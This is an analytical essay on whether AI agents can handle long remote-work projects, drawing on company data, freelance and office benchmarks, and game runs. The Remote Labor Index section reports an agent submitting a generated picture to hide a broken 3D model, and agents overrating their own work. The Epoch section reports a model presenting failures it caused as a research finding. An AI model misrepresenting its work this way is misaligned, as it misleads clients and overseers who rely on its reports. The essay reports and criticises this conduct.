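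These results come from a single training run. Before RL, the team also trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, so RL may explain only part of the improvement. Transfer also depends heavily on the environment. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary RL raised scores by 3.5 to 16.75 points on the benchmark that supplied the training tasks, but by about one point on tests with unfamiliar tools. A method that adapts the environment as the agent improves raised scores on the unfamiliar tests by 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as ordinary RL did.

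Longer practice isn't always better. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that letting agents take up to 50 turns per attempt during training helped on tasks that involved several apps but made training unstable on a simpler benchmark. Past a certain length, extra turns used more compute without increasing the reward. Developers may therefore do best with mostly short attempts and long ones only where the work requires them, much as Kokotajlo proposed.

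There is decent evidence that general habits carry over from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take perhaps an hour, and from office work to code. There is much less evidence that they carry over from checkable work to vague work, because nearly all of these tests have answers that a program can check. None of the experiments comes close to testing whether practice on day-long tasks prepares an agent for a job that lasts two weeks.

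### What counts as scaling

The debate usually treats "scaling" as training with more computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He knows figures that outsiders have to guess. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, with fewer than 10^26 operations in total. That is less than a sixth of the roughly 6 × 10^26 that Barnett and colleagues had expected RL alone to use once it matched pretraining.

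This weakens Ord's conclusion more than his arithmetic. He may be right that companies can't afford another millionfold increase in RL, but they evidently have other ways to improve their models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying progress may speed up even if training runs don't grow much, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

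Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the two statements are compatible. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

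Doubling the computing power for experiments would then speed up progress by 37%, even with the same researchers. Some algorithms also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one design saves 10% in a small run but quadruples efficiency in a run 100,000 times larger. It would be hard to tell whether the gain in the larger run came from the algorithm or from scale.

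If scaling means bigger training runs, Kaplan's statement counts against the idea that scaling alone will produce remote workers. But *AI 2027* doesn't rely on size alone, because OpenBrain needs several breakthroughs before its agents can do remote jobs. If scaling means putting more money, chips and researchers into pretraining and RL while improving both, the statement fits the *AI 2027* camp's account well. It also fits Erdil's prediction that companies would discover new methods as their computing power grew. The two camps disagree about whether the improvements so far are refinements of pretraining and RL or a different way of learning, and Kaplan's statement doesn't settle that.

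If better algorithms have produced most of the progress, that undermines Besiroglu's calculation that companies could afford only enough extra training computation for about one more big ability by 2030. Computation would be the wrong thing to count, and the limit on spending would tell us much less about how many abilities are still to come.

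## How agents do on real research and engineering work

AI companies now hand much of their research to agents, and OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well the agents do. These figures are a better guide to remote work than a benchmark score, because somebody wanted each result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described in September how the company's researchers use coding agents, and a second report with the same title updated the figures on 18 November. This work should still be easier for agents than the charity's donor report, because most of it involves software and the people giving the instructions know as much as anyone about what agents can do.

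### What OpenAI measured

For the September report, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed by having an AI classifier review its researchers' sessions and judge whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It counted anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

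The November comparison used an updated method, so its percentages don't continue the September series. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of this improvement may have come from the researchers, since OpenAI cautioned that they may have changed what they assigned to agents. Someone who has used a coding agent for months probably has a good idea of which jobs to do themselves. The September analysis also left out uncertain outcomes, which could make agents look better because it is harder to tell whether an agent satisfied a vague request.

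The kind of work affected agents' success more than its length did. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate. That is too harsh, because some of the remaining tasks probably succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

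We can put these results on METR's scale by fitting its curve to the two groups of tasks. I take the geometric midpoint of each group's range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as its typical task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months but faster than its earlier estimate of seven. The 80% horizon hardly grew, but that figure is much less reliable, because 16 minutes is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes.

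### An intern who needs supervision

In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It meant an AI that does well-defined research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents still couldn't finish most half-day tasks on their own.

The two statements are compatible because an intern is allowed to get help. In the six months before the September report, a human intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If exactly half of October's successes had needed help, the total success rate would have been 70%, twice the 35% that agents completed alone.

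OpenAI also said only that the intern could do some tasks that take a few days. On the October curve, agents would complete about 17% of 24-hour tasks unaided, but this extrapolates well beyond the curve's data. The definition covers well-defined tasks, but researchers presumably give agents some vague ones too.

A researcher may intervene because the agent asked a sensible question or because the researcher happened to notice that it had gone wrong. Asking a sensible question isn't a failure. The charity's analyst, for example, has to ask the finance director who counts as a donor. The published intervention rates don't separate these two cases. If most interventions correct errors that the agent missed, the intern lacks an essential part of long-horizon agency.

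The intern is clearly useful for some work. OpenAI's staff report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents wrote. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

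### What the agents cost

Even a capable agent won't replace a remote worker if it costs more than the worker does, and agents could become more expensive as they take on harder tasks. OpenAI values its researchers' agent use at the prices it charges outside customers:

| Agent use per researcher per day | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

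Emberson found that coding-agent use at OpenAI had recently been doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Median use was close to zero in February. Willison (2026) guessed that spending jumped in late July because employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, the same as an employee with that much in pay and overheads. At the 90th percentile, the agents cost $5.75 million a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models.

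Researchers seem to think the agents are worth a lot. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. To maintain its output after that trade, a team would need each remaining researcher's agents to do two-thirds of a colleague's work. If those agents cost $2,400 a day per researcher, the trade would save money only if a researcher cost more than $3,600 a day, or $900,000 a year. The answers are weak evidence of real productivity, though, because nobody had to make the trade.

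Part of the increase in spending comes from running more agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday, and in October it averaged 5.7. The median researcher's spending grew fourfold while agent time less than doubled, so an hour of agent time probably became about twice as expensive. OpenAI's possible explanations include a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the models and their harnesses behave.

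This somewhat supports the worry that harder work makes agents more expensive, but the relevant measure is the cost of each finished task, including failed attempts and the time the researcher spends helping. An agent that costs twice as much per hour can still be cheaper if it succeeds three times as often. The comparison would also be different at the charity, where an analyst paid $100 an hour costs $800 a day. Agents used as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher's would have to do the work of three analysts to pay for themselves.

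### How much benchmarks overstate real work

Naam thinks company data like these should replace extrapolations from benchmarks. He argues that benchmark designers need tasks a program can score, so they tend to choose tasks that are more clear-cut than real work.

His highest ratios compare the companies with the best models available on 1 September, for which he reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which he bases on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon (the developer's published document on the model's abilities and risks). These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He gets lower ratios, 33 and 41, by matching each company's data to a particular model, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly six or seven hours.

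OpenAI's published success rates support his estimate of 12 minutes for its internal horizon. The two groups of tasks gave 16 minutes, the same as the figure Faisal reported. The benchmark side of the comparison is weaker because it was reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Comparing time horizons at 50% success avoids the index and most of the extrapolation. The best public models METR has tested have a horizon of up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents have a horizon of about 2.2 hours on its researchers' tasks. That gap is about twelvefold, which is much smaller than Naam's ratios but still large.

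Much of the remaining gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures could come from whether the times are for people who already know the project. METR times newcomers, and work that takes them 27 hours might take an insider only 1.5 to 5.4 hours. OpenAI's figure of 2.2 hours is within that range, so the two sets of data may roughly agree if OpenAI's time estimates are for researchers who already know the code.

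That would make METR's chart less wrong than Naam suggests, but people still couldn't rely on it to predict when agents could replace experienced staff. If OpenAI's 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach 80 hours around the end of 2028, about a year and a half later than METR's trend implies. This forecast is very rough because it is based on only two dates and two groups of tasks.

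Naam also says the original *AI 2027* scenario gives horizons 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend heavily on the curve used. The formula in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, gives a horizon of about nine hours for October 2026. That is 35 times OpenAI's horizon if OpenAI's is 16 minutes, or 46 times if it is 12. If each doubling took 15% less time, as the caption of the scenario's widely shared graph said, the horizon would be about 18 hours.

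### Objections to Naam's comparison

Researchers may give agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. People outside OpenAI are giving longer tasks to Codex, its coding agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start and middle of 2026.

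Grouping tasks by length deals with part of this problem, because a researcher who starts delegating day-long tasks doesn't lower the success rate on three-hour ones. But the three-hour tasks delegated in October could still be vaguer or harder than those delegated in March. The objection therefore weakens Naam's claim that real horizons are growing slowly more than it weakens his claim that they are short. Researchers also keep some work for themselves because they expect agents to fail at it, which biases the results in the agents' favour.

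Another objection is that some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to reproduce a result that was only noise. A few impossible tasks can greatly reduce an 80% horizon, because even an agent that completes every other task will fail them. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, leaving them out would raise the October 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34 and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3.5. That would halve the gap at 80% success.

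Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, but complains that it hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. The figures Anthropic has released don't suggest that its agents work alone. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude itself. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that Anthropic's figure was still 0% at the next level up, which appears to mean full autonomy on a task.

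### Code that passes the tests

Benchmarks overstate how well agents do real work partly because automatic tests check only some of what makes code good. In March 2026, METR asked open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review changes written by AI. All the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real programming problems that Kwa and colleagues used to check METR's trend. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes.

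The agents in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate for current models could be lower. Unlike human contributors, they also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. Still, the result fits METR's broader finding that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

Maintainers' rejection of passing changes also helps explain why 80% horizons on real work might be so short. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, agents could succeed on at most 50% of first submissions, however easy the task, and would have no 80% horizon. A company can tolerate this if an engineer reviews each change. The problem would be bigger if an agent had to build on its own code for two weeks, because poor early choices would make the later work harder even if every test passed.

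### Judging what is worth doing

Tests help even less when the agent has to decide what to work on. METR's November update included tasks of this kind, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

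An evaluation has to measure something that matters, resist cheating and tell researchers something they don't already know, so a model could write a detailed, workable proposal that METR had no use for. Proposing an evaluation is similar to the charity analyst's first day, when the hard part is working out which report would help. The philosophy task tests judgement more directly, because the model has to recognise a good argument but doesn't have to carry out a project.

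Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, so these results don't show that judgement has stopped improving. The models were still much stronger at coding and optimisation, where they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested models against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to choose better research questions. Most human researchers would also struggle to improve on his questions, but the difference is still informative because both parts of the test used the same scholar as the standard. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concluded that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval.

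OpenAI's own researchers gave a more mixed account in interviews for the November report. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". OpenAI had sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those to people, but they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Codex's contribution to one successful model is weak evidence that agents have reliable judgement, but it is some evidence that they do more than carry out other people's plans.

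### From finished tasks to faster research

Narayanan argues that delegating tasks is very different from automating a whole process, and that neither necessarily speeds up progress. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code. These companies release new versions somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. At the charity, this work would include noticing that the finance director and the fundraising manager want different reports.

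Checking agents' work can also become a bottleneck. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Tracing the effects of a poorly chosen research question through six months of experiments would be much harder than tracing a wrong sign through a proof.

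Some evidence suggests that research at AI companies has sped up anyway. METR assessed Anthropic in November and estimated that its models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. If so, agents can speed up the development of the methods they still lack without working alone for weeks. Narayanan's software example challenges this part of the short-timeline argument most directly. However, METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The faster improvement on clearly defined tasks may also not extend to work with vaguer goals.

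## How agents do on freelance and office work

Agents at AI companies work mostly on software, for people who know how to manage them. Freelance work is more varied, and clients expect a finished result. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues) tested agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The best agent did 2.5% of them at least as well as the freelancer had. About a year later, the best agent did just over 21% that well.

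### 240 finished projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete and professionally done. The projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, videos, audio, data analysis and web applications. They took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Together they took over 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000.

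An agent receives the client's brief and input files and works alone. Three human judges compare its result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of judges accept. Scale Labs reports that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is weaker evidence of reliable judging when judges reject nearly every project, because they would agree on most projects even if they disagreed about which few to accept.

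| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

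The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest ones come from Scale Labs' leaderboards. In early July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but both developers now list 15.8%, a difference too small to matter. With only 240 projects, chance could move a score of 21% by about five points in either direction, and Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by just one project.

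Some of the increase came from better test conditions. In the first tests, agents had a budget of $30 per project, a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. But better models probably account for most of the gain. Brand and Burnham noted that Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the developers extended the time limit and installed more software.

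Even with 15.8% of its results acceptable, an agent may not be cheaper than a freelancer. If Fable 5 had spent the maximum of $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, while the median project was worth $200. It probably spent less, since the developers set that limit so that most projects would finish below it. But the client would also have to check the results to find the roughly one in six that were usable.

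### A redesigned bathroom

One freelance project required an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might not have noticed these faults.

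Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed model. The Center for AI Safety still judged that a client wouldn't accept this project or the other two examples of Fable 5's work it published. One of those was an engagement ring that looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

These failures have different causes. An agent that can't shape a ring's prongs lacks skill with 3D software or can't see what is wrong with the result. More practice at planning two-week projects wouldn't help much with that. An agent that replaces a bad 3D model with a good picture is hiding the problem when it should fix it or tell the client.

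Scale Labs sorted the failures of the agents it tested at launch into four groups. The shares add up to more than 100% because some projects failed in several ways.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurish work | 45.6% | Mostly poor vision, design skill or tools |
| Missing or unfinished parts | 35.7% | Stopping too early, or limits on time and tools |
| Corrupt, empty or wrong files | 17.6% | Mostly file handling |
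| Parts that don't match, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% | Poor coherence, or images generated separately |

A lack of long-horizon agency could explain at most about half of the failures, even if it caused every unfinished or inconsistent project, and the true share is probably well below that. In the early tests, agents that ran out of time would have left work unfinished however well they planned. Brand and Burnham also pointed out that agents often had to use a separate video generator, so its weaknesses affected their work. Programs such as Photoshop didn't run on the test computers.

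The July tests give better evidence of a problem with agency. Agents usually overrated their own work and rarely examined it critically, and adding the reviewer improved the results. Noticing mistakes is part of long-horizon agency, and these agents needed help from the harness to do it. But an AI reviewer misses many of the same mistakes.

The developers tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge that opened both results in the relevant software. They adjusted it until it matched the human acceptance rate for four earlier models or agents. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. It ranked the models almost correctly, which makes it useful for tracking progress. But a company that used it as a grader for RL would often reward work like the fake bathroom picture.

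### Longer projects are not harder

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for a project went up. If long-horizon agency were the main obstacle, agents would have done worst on the longest projects. On METR's curve for software tasks, with the slope it had for GPT-5, an agent that completed 16% of six-hour projects would complete only about 3% of sixty-hour ones.

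The agents still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a fast-moving game. But they took only minutes to produce some digital art and code that would have taken a person hours. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon is a poor summary of performance on the index, at least for now.

Planning and coherence may still matter in long jobs. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and thought the long ones mostly involved a lot of fiddly detail. One freelancer reported spending 60 hours on a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five short animations. Another spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments. Neither job involved a client who changed the brief partway through. Fable 5 also had only 38 successes across projects of different lengths, too few to reveal a modest decline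 on longer projects.

### What office benchmarks leave out

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared the index with two tests of office work, GDPval and APEX-Agents. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals devise tasks from 44 occupations. The data company Mercor based APEX-Agents on the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
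|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Typical work | Design, video and other media | Research and writing | Analysis for banks, consultancies and law firms |
| Material supplied | What the task needs | What the task needs | Much irrelevant material too |
| Who judges | People, against a professional's work | People, against a professional's work | AI, using a marking scheme |
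| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Models scored much lower on APEX-Agents, which had the shortest tasks, than on GDPval, whose tasks took a person more than three times as long. The irrelevant files in APEX-Agents may be one reason. For example, a task might ask whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, while the folder also holds another client's documents and privacy laws from elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the APEX-Agents developers revised tasks to make them harder for models, and the two tests use different definitions of success.

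GDPval's 74% includes ties, and GPT-5.2 Pro's work was better than the professional's in 60% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham argue that such results don't show that AI can already do most office jobs, because in all three tests the agent receives one fixed set of instructions and hands in one set of files. Nobody answers its questions, changes the goal or sends a draft back. The tasks also leave out the company's wider policies, plans and habits, which an employee has to keep in mind.

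A GDPval version of the donor report might give the agent a clean spreadsheet, tell it to exclude refunds and people who gave only once, years ago, and ask for totals by campaign. Somebody would already have done most of the analyst's job by cleaning the data and deciding what to count. Brand and Burnham expected high scores to change office work as coding agents had changed programming, with people spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

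Developers have started to test some of what these benchmarks leave out. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench tests whether an agent notices that information is missing and asks a useful question about it. The best model scores about 80 out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra scores about 65. Agents can therefore often ask questions such as who counts as a donor, at least when a test is designed around the missing information.

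Mercer's *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a test in which agents have to handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules through a simulated nine-hour day. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the other sixteen models completed fewer than 20%. The large gap between models suggests that this ability is improving quickly, but even the best model failed about three days in ten, and an analyst with that record would need close supervision.

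### Trying to replace Epoch's own staff

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, marking the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and got one attempt per task with no human help.

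Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues still counted this as failure, because an editor would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. They also warned against reading 65% as nearly two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

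In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably wonder why so many answers were missing. This mistake is much closer to the weakness that sceptics describe than an ugly ring is, because the agent had the information it needed and didn't check whether its own token limit had caused the failures.

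Hong and colleagues had also removed one task because the models had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models do well makes the remaining test harder than the staff's work as a whole. This case also shows how automation can spread through a job one task at a time, long before an agent can do the whole job.

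When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In November, Hong (2026) tested Astra, Fable 5.2 and four other models on Epoch's real work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard for an employee, although Astra and Fable 5.2 had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. About eleven tasks at one research organisation can't represent all office work, but the judges knew exactly what they wanted and would have used a good result, which is rarely true of a benchmark.

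### Clicking through ordinary software

Many remote jobs require using programs designed for a mouse and a screen. In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons for several fields besides software engineering. The best models had horizons of around an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests, but only about two minutes when they had to operate websites and desktop programs. These computer-use horizons were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate. METR thought poor tools might explain part of the gap.

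Models have since become much better at desktop tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI gives Claude Opus 5's score as 70.2%. GPT-6 Astra also scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a screen. Matthew Barnett's 2025 complaint that an agent got stuck because no button was labeled "next" is a poor guide to what these models can do.

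These scores can't be converted into METR's time horizons, because the 40 minutes are how long the agent worked, while METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take people. OSWorld 2.0 is also a newer test than the one METR used. The scores do show that an agent can keep clicking and typing towards a goal for much longer than two minutes. But using professional software takes more than knowing which button to press, and an architect's program is much harder to use than a web form. In July, the Center for AI Safety still considered computer use one of agents' greatest weaknesses.

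The best scores in late 2026 vary widely between kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to open-source software | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 99.4% of tasks |
| Ordinary desktop programs | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| A simulated working day | ORGWorld | 69.6% of days |
| Regular work at Epoch AI, October | Epoch's own tasks | 65% of requirements |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | 21.3% of projects |

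The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so 72.6% in one row isn't necessarily better than 65% in another. But Scale Labs publishes both the top and the bottom scores, and the 78-point gap between them is too large for scoring alone to explain. Software has automatic tests, plenty of public examples and text that a model can read directly, while a bathroom design has none of these. METR's 27-hour horizon for software therefore can't be used as an estimate for remote work in general.

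### A rising tide

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech studied a much broader range of office tasks. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, and experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI models' output. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

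Mertens and colleagues found little evidence that automation happens in "crashing waves", in which AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at a narrow group of tasks, then moves on to another group. They contrast this with a "rising tide", in which AI improves gradually at many tasks at once.

METR's figures suggest that success rates rose faster than they did on the MIT tasks. On METR's curve, GPT-5 would complete 58% of 90-minute tasks. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, the best model fifteen months earlier would have completed about 30%. Success rates on the MIT tasks started at about 60% and rose by a little over ten points.

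The two sets of results differ in how strongly success depends on task length. In METR's formula, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If horizons on the MIT tasks also doubled every seven months, β would have to be about 0.3, instead of GPT-5's 0.81, to produce such a small improvement. An agent that completed 70% of 90-minute tasks would then complete about 54% of fifteen-hour tasks, compared with 27% at GPT-5's β. This calculation is rough, but it is consistent with the flat results on the Remote Labor Index.

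Both patterns can be real. METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, where longer tasks are usually harder. Thousands of tasks from very different occupations will include easy and hard ones at every length, so their average changes slowly even if models suddenly master some of them. Mertens and colleagues also set an easier standard, asking whether text was good enough to use rather than requiring a working program or a design as good as a professional's.

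Mertens and colleagues expect success rates on most text-based tasks to reach 88–97% by 2030 if recent trends continue. They count any work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, a low standard that matters when someone has to build on the work. The charity's analyst would complete about fifty 90-minute tasks in two weeks. At those success rates, two to six of them would be unusable, and the finance director would need a way to identify them.

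### How the two camps can use these results

Agents have improved quickly, which gives some support to the view that more training will be enough. The odds that the best agent would complete a project on the Remote Labor Index grew about tenfold in roughly a year. Another tenfold increase would raise the automation rate from 21% to about 74%. That forecast is very rough, because part of the growth came from giving agents 24 hours instead of one, which can't be repeated, and recent gains have been smaller. Still, anyone who expects agents to remain below 30% for years now has to explain why progress would slow sharply.

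Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he called it "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and noted that this leaves out dealing with other people and most actual jobs. People in the short-timeline camp can therefore accept his verdict without claiming that the model could replace the charity's analyst.

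The sceptics' best evidence comes from Epoch's own office, where the leading models had the background information a new employee would have and still misread their own results. The failures on the Remote Labor Index support the sceptics less, because many come from weak vision and unfamiliar software, and Erdil himself guessed that AI would learn to handle images and sound properly before it mastered agency. A rapid rise in scores on the index in 2027 would therefore fit both his forecast and that of *AI 2027*. He would find it harder to explain agents that could run Epoch's experiments, notice when a result came from their own mistake, and redo the work without being told.

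## Two tests the sceptics named: unfamiliar games and revenue

In March 2025, on his podcast with Barnett, Erdil said he would change his mind if he saw a clear, rapid trend on a test of agency that he could trust, and gave games as an example. He would be impressed if models suddenly got much better at Pokémon, and more impressed if they became competent at games for which they had never seen a walkthrough. That would impress him even more than fast revenue growth, which had already led him to shorten his forecast. Since then, models have improved enormously at games, and AI revenue has grown faster than he expected.

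### Pokémon with less help

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Erdil had watched, took about 35,000 actions to get near the third of Pokémon Red's eight gyms. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by qingze, reports that the model's harness helped a great deal by reading facts directly from the game's memory and supplying a navigation tool. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes a promising run that ended because Claude didn't realise it had to talk to a character called Bill.

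Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a sister version, in May 2025, but with a stronger harness. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* treats Claude's runs as the best test of the model itself because other projects give more help. Claude needed another year to finish. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* records where it got stuck:

| Model | Obstacle | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
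| Opus 4.5 | An office building, for about 50,000 steps | It had decided that items on the floor were worthless, and the key it needed was on the floor |
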